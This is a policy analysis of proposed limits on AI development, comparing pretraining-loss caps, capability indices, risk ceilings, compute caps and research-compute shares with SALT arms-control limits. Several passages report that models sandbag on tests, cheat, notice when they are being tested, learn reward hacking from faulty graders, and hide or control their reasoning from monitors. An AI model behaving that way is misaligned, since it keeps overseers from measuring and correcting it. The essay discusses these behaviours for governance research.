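Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the disclosure, published his own company's loss figures and agreed that developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. But he argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

His evidence included OpenAI's own models. The table combines the losses and scores reported by 机器之心 with public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The internal scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

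| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5, a larger model, has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. An agreement between companies not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Epoch's public scores also place o3 above GPT-4.5, with non-overlapping confidence intervals of 143.9 to 148.9 for o3 and 131.4 to 139.3 for GPT-4.5.

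Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model that predicts text very well has at least a certain level of ability, but one that predicts it less well may still have been trained to be much more capable. Loss is therefore poorly suited to setting a limit on capability, which requires an upper bound.

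A limit on pretraining loss has the same problem as SALT I's limit on launchers. Developers can get more capability from a pretrained model with a given loss by using reinforcement learning or letting the finished model think for longer. The effect can be large. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On Epoch's index, the first GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might have permitted most of a 26-point rise.

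Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how quickly the yield grows. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and calculated the loss of the pretrained model behind each one. He then fitted the equation

**ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date**,

in which c is the yearly gain among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so 52 per cent of the progress would have continued with the loss held still. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

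Suppose a dangerous ability lies 20 points above the best model that developers can currently build at the permitted loss. They would reach it in 2.9 years at 6.9 points a year, compared with 1.5 years at 13.3 points. The problem is less severe than for a compute cap with a small margin, but the limit still only delays the ability. Ho and colleagues' figures imply about the same slowdown from a freeze on compute, which would also leave a little over half of the progress in place.

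Ivanov doubts that his figure would carry over to the leading companies, and it could be too high or too low for them. Open models often learn from the answers of stronger closed ones, so some of their gains at equal loss may depend on better pretraining elsewhere. A limit on everyone would remove that help, but it would also push the leading companies to put more money and talent into reinforcement learning. Anthropic's recent models suggest there is still plenty to gain there. Between June and August 2026, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, while the score on the company's index rose from 169.9 to 174.6.

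### Ways to make loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection was that developers could easily manipulate the measure. Companies normally have a reason to inflate their benchmark scores, but under a limit they would have a reason to lower them. Lowering a coding or research score means giving up abilities that customers pay for, whereas customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. A developer could make the loss look worse by changing how the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters) declines at the end of pretraining, or by switching to a method that doesn't predict the next token. The finished model might be just as good.

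*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its loss is infinite on any test text that contains a Z. The model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones may exist, and it could be hard to say what counts as cheating when a company has an ordinary technical reason to change its training objective.

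Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the pretraining code and data, and briefly train the model further to see whether its predictions quickly improve. If they do, the company has probably hidden an ability the model already had. These checks would catch many tricks but would also reveal some of the company's most valuable secrets to auditors.

Comparing models from different companies is an easier problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one company divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first model's loss is 0.90 per token, its total loss is 900, and the second model's loss per token is 900/1,300 ≈ 0.69. The second would appear to be inside Pachocki's window and the first well outside it. Dividing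 the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

The choice of test text may matter less than critics feared. Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measured loss only on code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov's main result hardly changed whether he used code, web pages or a mixture of other texts. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

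### Pretraining and the risks of reinforcement learning

Kaplan also argued that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. If companies can't improve pretraining, they may apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks with automatic grading, and a mistake in any grader can reward bad behaviour. More reinforcement learning amplifies the effect of these mistakes and can teach a model to pursue a high score for its own sake. Some recent incidents of misbehaviour were connected with faulty training tasks.

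Kaplan published results from automated tests for misaligned behaviour as evidence that better pretraining helps. Lower scores are better. The company's smallest model of that generation, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. He called this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it noticed. The comparison gives some reason to think that a stronger pretrained model is easier to train well. But it varies only the pretrained model, so it doesn't measure what happens when a company compensates for a weaker one with more reinforcement learning.

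Pachocki worries instead that as pretraining improves, models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI has found this, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could control what appeared in its reasoning better than earlier models could. He answers that better pretraining also produces better monitors. That is possible, but a monitor can't read reasoning that a model never wrote down. The evidence doesn't settle which kind of training is riskier, so it favors putting some limit on both over leaving pretraining unlimited.

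### The AI Futures assessment

Larsen and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop. They consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree that for some months they won't train models with lower perplexity than those they already have. They conclude that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI, because it is incomplete, open to manipulation, and would create an overhang of better methods that companies had discovered but not yet used.

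The most serious objection to a limit on loss is that pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that does research better than any human. Such an AI could help build still stronger systems while the limit stayed in force, so the limit would fail when it was most needed.

Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway, because a first standard could be amended when someone found a way around it, and companies could add restrictions on later training. Pachocki had already listed some weaknesses, including that a developer cannot tell from a loss figure which dangers to expect. This troubles Larsen and colleagues less, because they want AI development to slow down immediately and so don't need to identify the right moment to slow it. But they object that Pachocki did not say who would judge whether companies were keeping to the limit.

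### Composite indices

A limit based on a capability index, which scores finished models, would count gains that loss misses. Kaplan wants companies to keep loss as an early warning and also track a measure such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Reinforcement learning raises the index score directly, and longer thinking or better tools also raise it if testers allow them.

The index follows the method that Ho and colleagues used to combine benchmarks. If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, the expected score is

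**1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)**,

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. When a(C − D) is 4 the model scores 98.2 per cent, and when it is 6 it scores 99.8. A large difference in capability then changes the result by less than two percentage points, which a few badly worded questions could hide.

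An index therefore becomes less precise for the strongest models, where precision would matter most to enforcing a limit. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of online notes on Anthropic's use of the index, reports that most available benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain. The score also depended on which benchmarks Anthropic included. Testers can write harder benchmarks, but they have to keep doing so as models improve.

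A limit would also need one official version of the index. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same notes. Few of these overlap with Epoch's public data, so scores on the two scales are not directly comparable. For the models in the table above, the scores differ by up to about two points. At the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites for the frontier as a whole, two points is about six weeks of progress, and a company near the limit would argue over that difference.

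Kaplan thinks an index would be hard for companies to manipulate, since they would have to make a worse product or lie about it. This is true of an index based on everyday usefulness, but less true of one based on a fixed list of published tests. A company could train its model to fail those tests and little else. Lifland and colleagues recommend including private benchmarks to make this harder.

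A general capability index is also an imperfect measure of danger. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that recent gains may be concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A model could reach a limit on the index because it is excellent at proofs, yet be fairly harmless, while a model trained narrowly on biology could help someone make a weapon and still score well below the limit. Models can therefore become more dangerous without scoring higher, much as missiles could carry more warheads under SALT I's limits on launchers. Capping measured capability instead of compute reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

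### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Testers can instead look for specific dangerous abilities. A developer or regulator first describes a way that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone with little training make a biological weapon. Experts then work out which abilities a model would need, write tests for them, and decide what the developer must do if a model passes, such as improve security, withhold the model or stop training it.

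Kaplan proposes to track two such abilities: evading the monitors that watch for misbehaviour, and speeding up AI research, which he would judge partly by how much of the work humans still do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that AI's share of model development deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

Research ability is already difficult to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's measurements of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Suppose, in round numbers, that the best model has a horizon of 20 hours, that the horizon doubles every four months, and that a government forbids models with a horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of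 work. The limit is then three doublings, or one year, away.

To enforce this limit, testers would need tasks that take a skilled person a month. To compare models with one human attempt at each of 50 such tasks, they would have to pay for 8,000 hours of expert work, about four years for one person. The models might change several times before this work was finished. Testers could instead estimate how long each task would take, but the limit would then depend on their guesses.

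Specific thresholds also cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Pachocki expects important new abilities that developers "may not be testing for" yet. That possibility is the best argument for keeping a general measure alongside the specific ones.

### Ceilings on risk

A government could also limit risk directly. Lifland and colleagues would have outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and forbid it to exceed a maximum. They consider this the best approach in principle. It would give companies a reason to use safer methods that are ten times less efficient, which neither a compute cap nor an index would do. A company with strong evidence that its next model was safe could build it.

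Their example of a ceiling is a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. If the risk stayed at that level for a year, it would add up to

1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup> ≈ 11 per cent.

Few people would accept that figure from one company, let alone several, so a real ceiling would have to be far lower. Assessors would then have to distinguish between very small probabilities of an event that has never happened. Nobody could check their estimates against outcomes, as insurers do each year with car accidents. Lifland and colleagues recognise that the estimates would be subjective, and that this makes the system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than their simpler proposals. Two honest assessors could easily differ by a factor of ten, and a company would have a strong incentive to hire the one with the lower estimate.

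### Forecasts before a model exists

A developer can test whether a model exceeds a capability limit only after training it, and by then someone could steal the model or secretly use it. The SALT I limit on launchers did not have this problem, because each country could tell whether a silo was allowed before building it.

Frequent tests during training reduce the overshoot. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy called for tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch gains from further training and better tools. A developer can also forecast a large model's results by training several small models with the intended method, measuring how their results improve with size, and extending the curve. Pretraining loss can be predicted quite accurately this way, and Kaplan values loss as a research tool partly because it helps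 researchers forecast how strong a model will be.

Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) forecasts the scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. The forecasts were within two percentage points on four benchmarks but were off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four, where scores also varied a good deal between checkpoints of the same model. The larger model took about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, so frontier developers would have to forecast over a much greater range of compute.

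*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to forecast how well models would perform as agents. Some predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then used it to predict the scores. These methods all rely on old relationships holding for new models. This is risky when developers change their training methods, and the table of losses shows how much can change in a year. An analyst who predicted capability from pretraining loss in mid-2024 would have badly underestimated o3.

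A regulator could allow for errors by stopping runs that are forecast to come close to the limit. If the frontier moves at 16.6 ECI points a year, a five-point margin would set companies back about three and a half months. They would probably accept that more readily than a margin of several years, but specific dangers might require the longer margin, because a forecaster can't extend a curve for an ability that no small model shows. Mowshowitz quotes a related complaint about OpenAI's chart from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

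### Why tests can understate ability

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model can fail despite having the ability if the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it too little time, or left out a tool it needed. Drawing out everything a model can do is called elicitation, and scores depend heavily on how much effort goes into it. Test results share the weakness that Kaplan found in loss, since both give a lower bound on capability and enforcing a limit requires an upper bound.

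Outside testers often have less to work with than the developer. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post, a critic of Anthropic wrote that Britain's AI Safety Institute seemed to have received only shallow access to that model. Users would have far more time with it and could apply methods invented after the institute's tests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters. That matters because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question looks the same in the results as one that doesn't know the answer.

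A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR looked for this when it tested GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system's review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not sandbagging. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading.

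This was good evidence for GPT-5, but it depended on reasoning that testers could read. Pachocki expects that such audits will work less well as loss falls into the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and that models will recognise tests more often. The best check against sandbagging may therefore weaken when the limit begins to matter. Training the model further on the tested task is more robust because it can bring out abilities the model doesn't show on its own, but testers need deep access to the model.

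### What testers would have to see

Access for inspectors is the largest political obstacle. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the information a country needs to judge whether its rival is complying can also expose weaknesses in the rival that the country could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can verify compliance without exposing too much. Daley gives the example of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than results from seismology, and the two countries failed to agree on a complete ban.

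SALT I avoided most of this tension because satellite photographs of silos revealed little else. Chip inspectors have to enter the building, and capability testers have to run the model itself, preferably with its safety filters off, its reasoning visible and the best tools available. A Chinese tester of an American model would learn what it could do to Chinese computer networks, and could save its answers to train a Chinese model. This would reveal considerably more than letting inspectors lift the nose cone off a missile.

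Within one country the problem is easier. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, who would test models that the public can't see. According to Kaplan's figures, Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its best released model. That gap is about five months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, and evaluators who tested only released products would miss it. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, which would give evaluators time to test it.

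Rivals could try to reveal less by agreeing on a set of tests, running them in a sealed facility and reporting only whether the model stayed below the limit. Inspectors would still have to know that the model was the country's best one and was tested at full strength. They could hardly search for a better model, because a model's parameters fit on an ordinary disk. They could instead check whether the country had used enough chips to train one, but then they would have to count compute.

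## Tightening and combining limits

Governments could lower a compute cap every year as algorithms improve, or add limits on things the cap doesn't cover. SALT II limited launchers, as SALT I had, and added ceilings on MIRVed missiles and on the warheads each missile could carry. By then both countries had thousands of MIRV warheads in service, and the negotiators set the ceilings high enough to allow most of them. A compute cap meant to hold AI capability steady would have to fall about sixfold a year on the central estimate of algorithmic progress. Within three years it would apply to training runs too small for inspectors to find.

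### The warhead limits in SALT II

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* set four ceilings, each inside the one before.

| What each country counted | Ceiling |
|---|---:|
| Long-range missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 |
| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
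| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 |

The treaty also froze the yield of each missile. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more reentry vehicles than it had carried in a flight test by 1 May 1979. Each country could add one new type of light ICBM with up to ten, and no submarine missile could carry more than 14. A country that filled every place with the most heavily loaded missiles could therefore have had

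820 × 10 + 380 × 14 = 13,520 warheads

on its MIRVed missiles. The whole American missile force carried about 7,300 separately aimed warheads once its first MIRV programme was complete. Its 550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidons came to 1,046, or 154 fewer than the treaty allowed. The Navy could also have put four more warheads on each Poseidon.

The ceilings were high partly because they came late. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* traces the figures of 2,400 and 1,320 to an earlier aide-memoire. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty almost nine years after the first Minuteman III went on alert. Negotiators who limit a weapon already in service must either persuade its owners to destroy some or set the limit above the number they have.

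Even so, the freeze on warheads per missile probably mattered. Schlesinger thought Soviet engineers could fit 20 small warheads on each of their largest missiles. Limiting some 300 of those missiles to ten warheads each would therefore rule out 3,000 more. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty, and neither country ratified it. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that both honoured its terms until 1986.

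AI has no close equivalent of a limit on warheads per missile. A government can try to restrict research into better training methods, but it can't freeze the capability a developer gets from each FLOP. It can still reduce the number of FLOP.

### A schedule for a falling cap

To hold capability steady, governments would have to divide the cap each year by that year's gain in efficiency. A cap that starts at K<sub>0</sub> would stand after t years at

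**K<sub>t</sub> = K<sub>0</sub> / g<sup>t</sup>**.

The table applies this to the MIRI draft treaty's ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest group of chips the draft allows to go undeclared, would take to reach the cap if efficiency grows sixfold a year.

| Years after the start | Cap if efficiency triples yearly | Cap if efficiency grows sixfold yearly | Time for 16 H100s to reach the sixfold cap |
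|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 13 hours |

At the sixfold rate, the cap falls to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, after ln(100)/ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years. After that, the ban would cover some runs that nobody has to report. Governments could lower the reporting threshold too, but someone who means to break the ban would not report the run anyway.

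The hardware limit would have to fall just as fast. At the start, a violator with 16 undeclared chips needs two years to reach the cap, long enough to make the attempt unattractive. To keep that time at two years, governments would have to cut the hardware limit from 16 chips to one within ln(16)/ln(6) ≈ 1.5 years. They could register new chips at the factory, but inspectors would struggle to find those already sold. Once the hardware limit reaches one chip, lowering the cap further would mainly restrain developers who were going to obey it.

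Slower research would lengthen the schedule. If a ban on research cut the yearly gain from 6 times to √6 times, or about 2.4, the cap would take 5.1 years to fall to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A falling cap might also slow research by itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI time horizons. But the model relies on OpenAI's total spending on compute, whereas a cap on the size of each run would not limit a company's total spending on small experiments.

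The schedule also treats developers as if they all improved at the same rate. Suppose the cap falls at the pace of the leading company, which becomes six times as efficient each year, while a rival becomes only three times as efficient. After two years the cap has fallen by a factor of 36 and the rival's methods have improved by a factor of 9, so the rival can build only what a quarter of the original cap would have allowed, while the leader can still build what the full cap would have allowed. Regulators would also depend on companies to report how fast efficiency is growing, and a company that wanted a looser cap would have a reason to report slow progress.

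### Who may change the number

A treaty amendment is the slowest way to lower a cap. Under SALT II, amendments required the same procedures as the treaty itself, including ratification in both countries. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, could discuss changes but not impose them. If governments took two years to agree on a new compute cap while efficiency grew sixfold a year, developers could by then do under the old cap what had taken 36 times as much compute when talks began.

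A regulator can act faster if the law lets it change the compute threshold on its own. The European Commission has that power, but California's Department of Technology does not. The emergency power in the MIRI draft is faster still, but either the United States or China could end an emergency cut after thirty days by refusing to extend it.

Governments could instead write the reductions into the agreement, as SALT II did with its step from 2,400 to 2,250. A sixfold yearly reduction is about 14 per cent a month. A country that wanted to stop the cap from falling would then have to persuade the others, whereas under an ordinary treaty the country that wants a lower cap has to persuade them. But negotiators would have to guess the rate of progress years ahead. If they assume threefold yearly progress and the true figure is sixfold, the effective limit doubles every year.

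Whatever the procedure, tightening a cap will usually be harder than loosening it. A company that has bought chips for a large run loses the run when the cap falls, and it knows exactly what it has lost. The people who benefit are scattered, and if the cap works they see nothing happen. Rivals will also disagree about how to share the burden, because a lower cap takes most from the country whose advantage lies in chips. Loosening needs much less agreement. Trump ended the federal reporting rule by signing an order, and suspicion of Japan was enough for the naval powers to raise their battleship limit.

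Political support for slowing AI may also be too unsteady for repeated cuts. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes a consensus in Washington and San Francisco that grows and shrinks by the week, and says nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. This is a reason to agree on a schedule of cuts while support is strong.

### Compute as a filter for tests

Regulators could use a compute threshold only to select models for capability tests. Developers could then train above it as long as their models passed. Regulators could set the threshold far below the level of danger, because a developer whose model must be tested loses some time and money but can keep the model if it passes. The 50 to 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in mid-2025 were few enough for a well-funded agency to test.

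The filter becomes outdated as fast as a cap does, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below it. But lowering the filter doesn't ban any models, so developers have less reason to oppose it. Regulators can also require testing for other reasons, such as when a small model was distilled from one above the threshold.

However, a filter followed by tests misses a dangerous model if either part misses it. Suppose the filter picks out 90 per cent of dangerous models and the tests recognise 80 per cent of those. Together they stop 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent, fewer than either would alone. If a cap and a capability limit each applied to every model, a dangerous model would have to escape both. Only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent would do so if the two limits' mistakes were unrelated. That arrangement is safer, but it forbids large harmless models and requires someone to test every small one.

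Regulators can also use capability tests to decide when to change a compute limit. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government track the best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust its compute rules as their scores rise. Regulators would not have to forecast algorithmic progress, but they would see its results only after someone had built a more capable model.

### Limits on the share of compute spent on research

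A cap on training runs does not limit a company's experiments, so the company can keep improving its methods. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting all the compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, including experiments, training data, AI researchers and final training runs. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities.

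Safety research and capability research overlap, so a company could label capability work as safety work. Lifland and colleagues would therefore require companies to publish their safety results and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to find a better training method would pay the whole cost and share the method with its competitors. Under the proposal, the safety share would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that misusing all of it would do little harm.

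*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the group's November proposal, would cap the share of compute for capability research at 15 per cent from January 2027. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs by purpose. Work that helped both safety and capability would count as capability research. The company would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. In an invented example, the share for capability research falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and the share for customers rises from 19 per cent to 51 per cent.

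Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15 per cent cap would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term refers to a period in which AI does most AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking control, and that governments should therefore use it to set up something more durable.

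The estimate depends on how soon the explosion would otherwise come and how much research slows when it has less compute. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's findings at Anthropic. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. To surpass people at everything else, AI might also need data from other fields that automated research can't supply. If he is right, a cap starting in January 2027 would take effect well before the most dangerous period.

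Two rules of thumb suggest how much the cap would slow research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

**software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>**.

Cutting the share from 66 to 15 per cent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. With the same labour, software progress slows by a factor of 4.4<sup>0.45</sup> ≈ 1.9. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes the explosion about five times as fast, which implies that the cap would slow it by a factor of about 2.8. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take 1.9 to 2.8 years. A delay of about one year is therefore reasonable if the explosion is near and fast, although the 66 per cent figure is only illustrative.

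A fixed share has the same weakness as a fixed number of launchers, because the total can still grow. If a company's stock of chips triples every year, then sixteen months after the cap takes effect, 15 per cent of the stock provides as much compute as 66 per cent did at the start. To hold research compute steady, the government would have to cut the share to 5 per cent after one year and under 2 per cent after two.

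Lifland and colleagues raise a different problem, that a constant share adds most of its extra time at low levels of capability. If the cap makes everything take three times as long, a stage that would have lasted a year gains two years, but a later and probably more dangerous stage that would have lasted a month gains only two months. A rule that companies may use only older models for research works better at that later stage. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, using the compute cap for an immediate slowdown and the age rule for a lasting one.

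Verification is less intrusive than in capability tests but far from simple. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a longer version of the November plan on its own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a determined company could get around the basic logging. They worry most about research done on someone else's chips and capability work that is falsely labelled. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

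Compute for safety research can come from capability research or from serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources. Taking compute from customers leaves the pace of AI unchanged. In Gan's model, if AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance to 51 per cent. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves per unit of compute, which nobody has measured, but they suggest that a rule on shares of compute could be worth having even if it hardly slowed AI.

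### What builds up under each limit

Each of these limits can create an overhang, a store of unused progress that someone can release quickly when the limit ends or breaks. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes it as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. SALT II addressed a similar problem with missiles by barring each country from storing spare ICBMs at its launch sites beyond normal needs and from developing a system to reload silos rapidly, because either would have let it launch far more missiles than it had launchers.

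| Limit | What builds up unused | How someone could release it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on training runs | Chips, and methods that need large runs | Start a large run |
| Cap lowered every year | Chips and nearly all better methods | Start a large run with the new methods |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Better pretraining methods | Use them, leak them or steal them |
| Cap on the share for research | Compute now serving customers | Reassign the chips |
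| Minimum age for models used in research | Finished models | Put the newest model to work |

A stricter limit builds up more unused capacity. In the earlier example, with compute growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, three years under a fixed compute cap leave enough unused chips for a run with 91 times the permitted compute. A cap that held capability steady would also leave the better methods unused, increasing the gap to 27<sup>3</sup>, or almost 20,000 times. In practice the gap would be smaller, because methods untested in large runs may not work at that scale, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them.

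Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, concludes from this that governments should slow research as well as training runs. A stock of unused methods could cause a burst of progress once regulators approved the next run, and a foreign government could steal the methods before then. A cap on the share of compute used for research would limit this stock, but it would leave companies with chips they could switch back to research at once.

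Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later does more harm than the earlier delay did good. Three years under a fixed cap would hold the frontier back by about 1.4 years. If the cap then ended and developers made up the whole delay within months, people would still have had those three years to prepare with less capable AI. But they would also face a sudden jump in AI capabilities, perhaps just when an agreement had collapsed and trust was lowest.

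The jump could be very large under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China. Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030 while the stock of chips kept growing, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. Forethought calculates that if every tenfold increase in compute made an explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

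Plan A's safeguard is that the United States and China could each threaten to destroy the other's data centres. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within American reach. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own chips and much of its economy in return. The rival might also have already copied its best model elsewhere.

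Forethought leans towards the opposite order, with governments first stopping chip production and then letting software improve slowly. Like SALT I, this fixes the number of units while their yield rises. Its main drawbacks are that better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that a larger model whose reasoning people can read may be safer than a smaller one made powerful by opaque methods. Forethought isn't sure which course is safer, but notes that governments could switch from the chip limit to Plan A by building more data centres, while switching the other way would mean destroying them.
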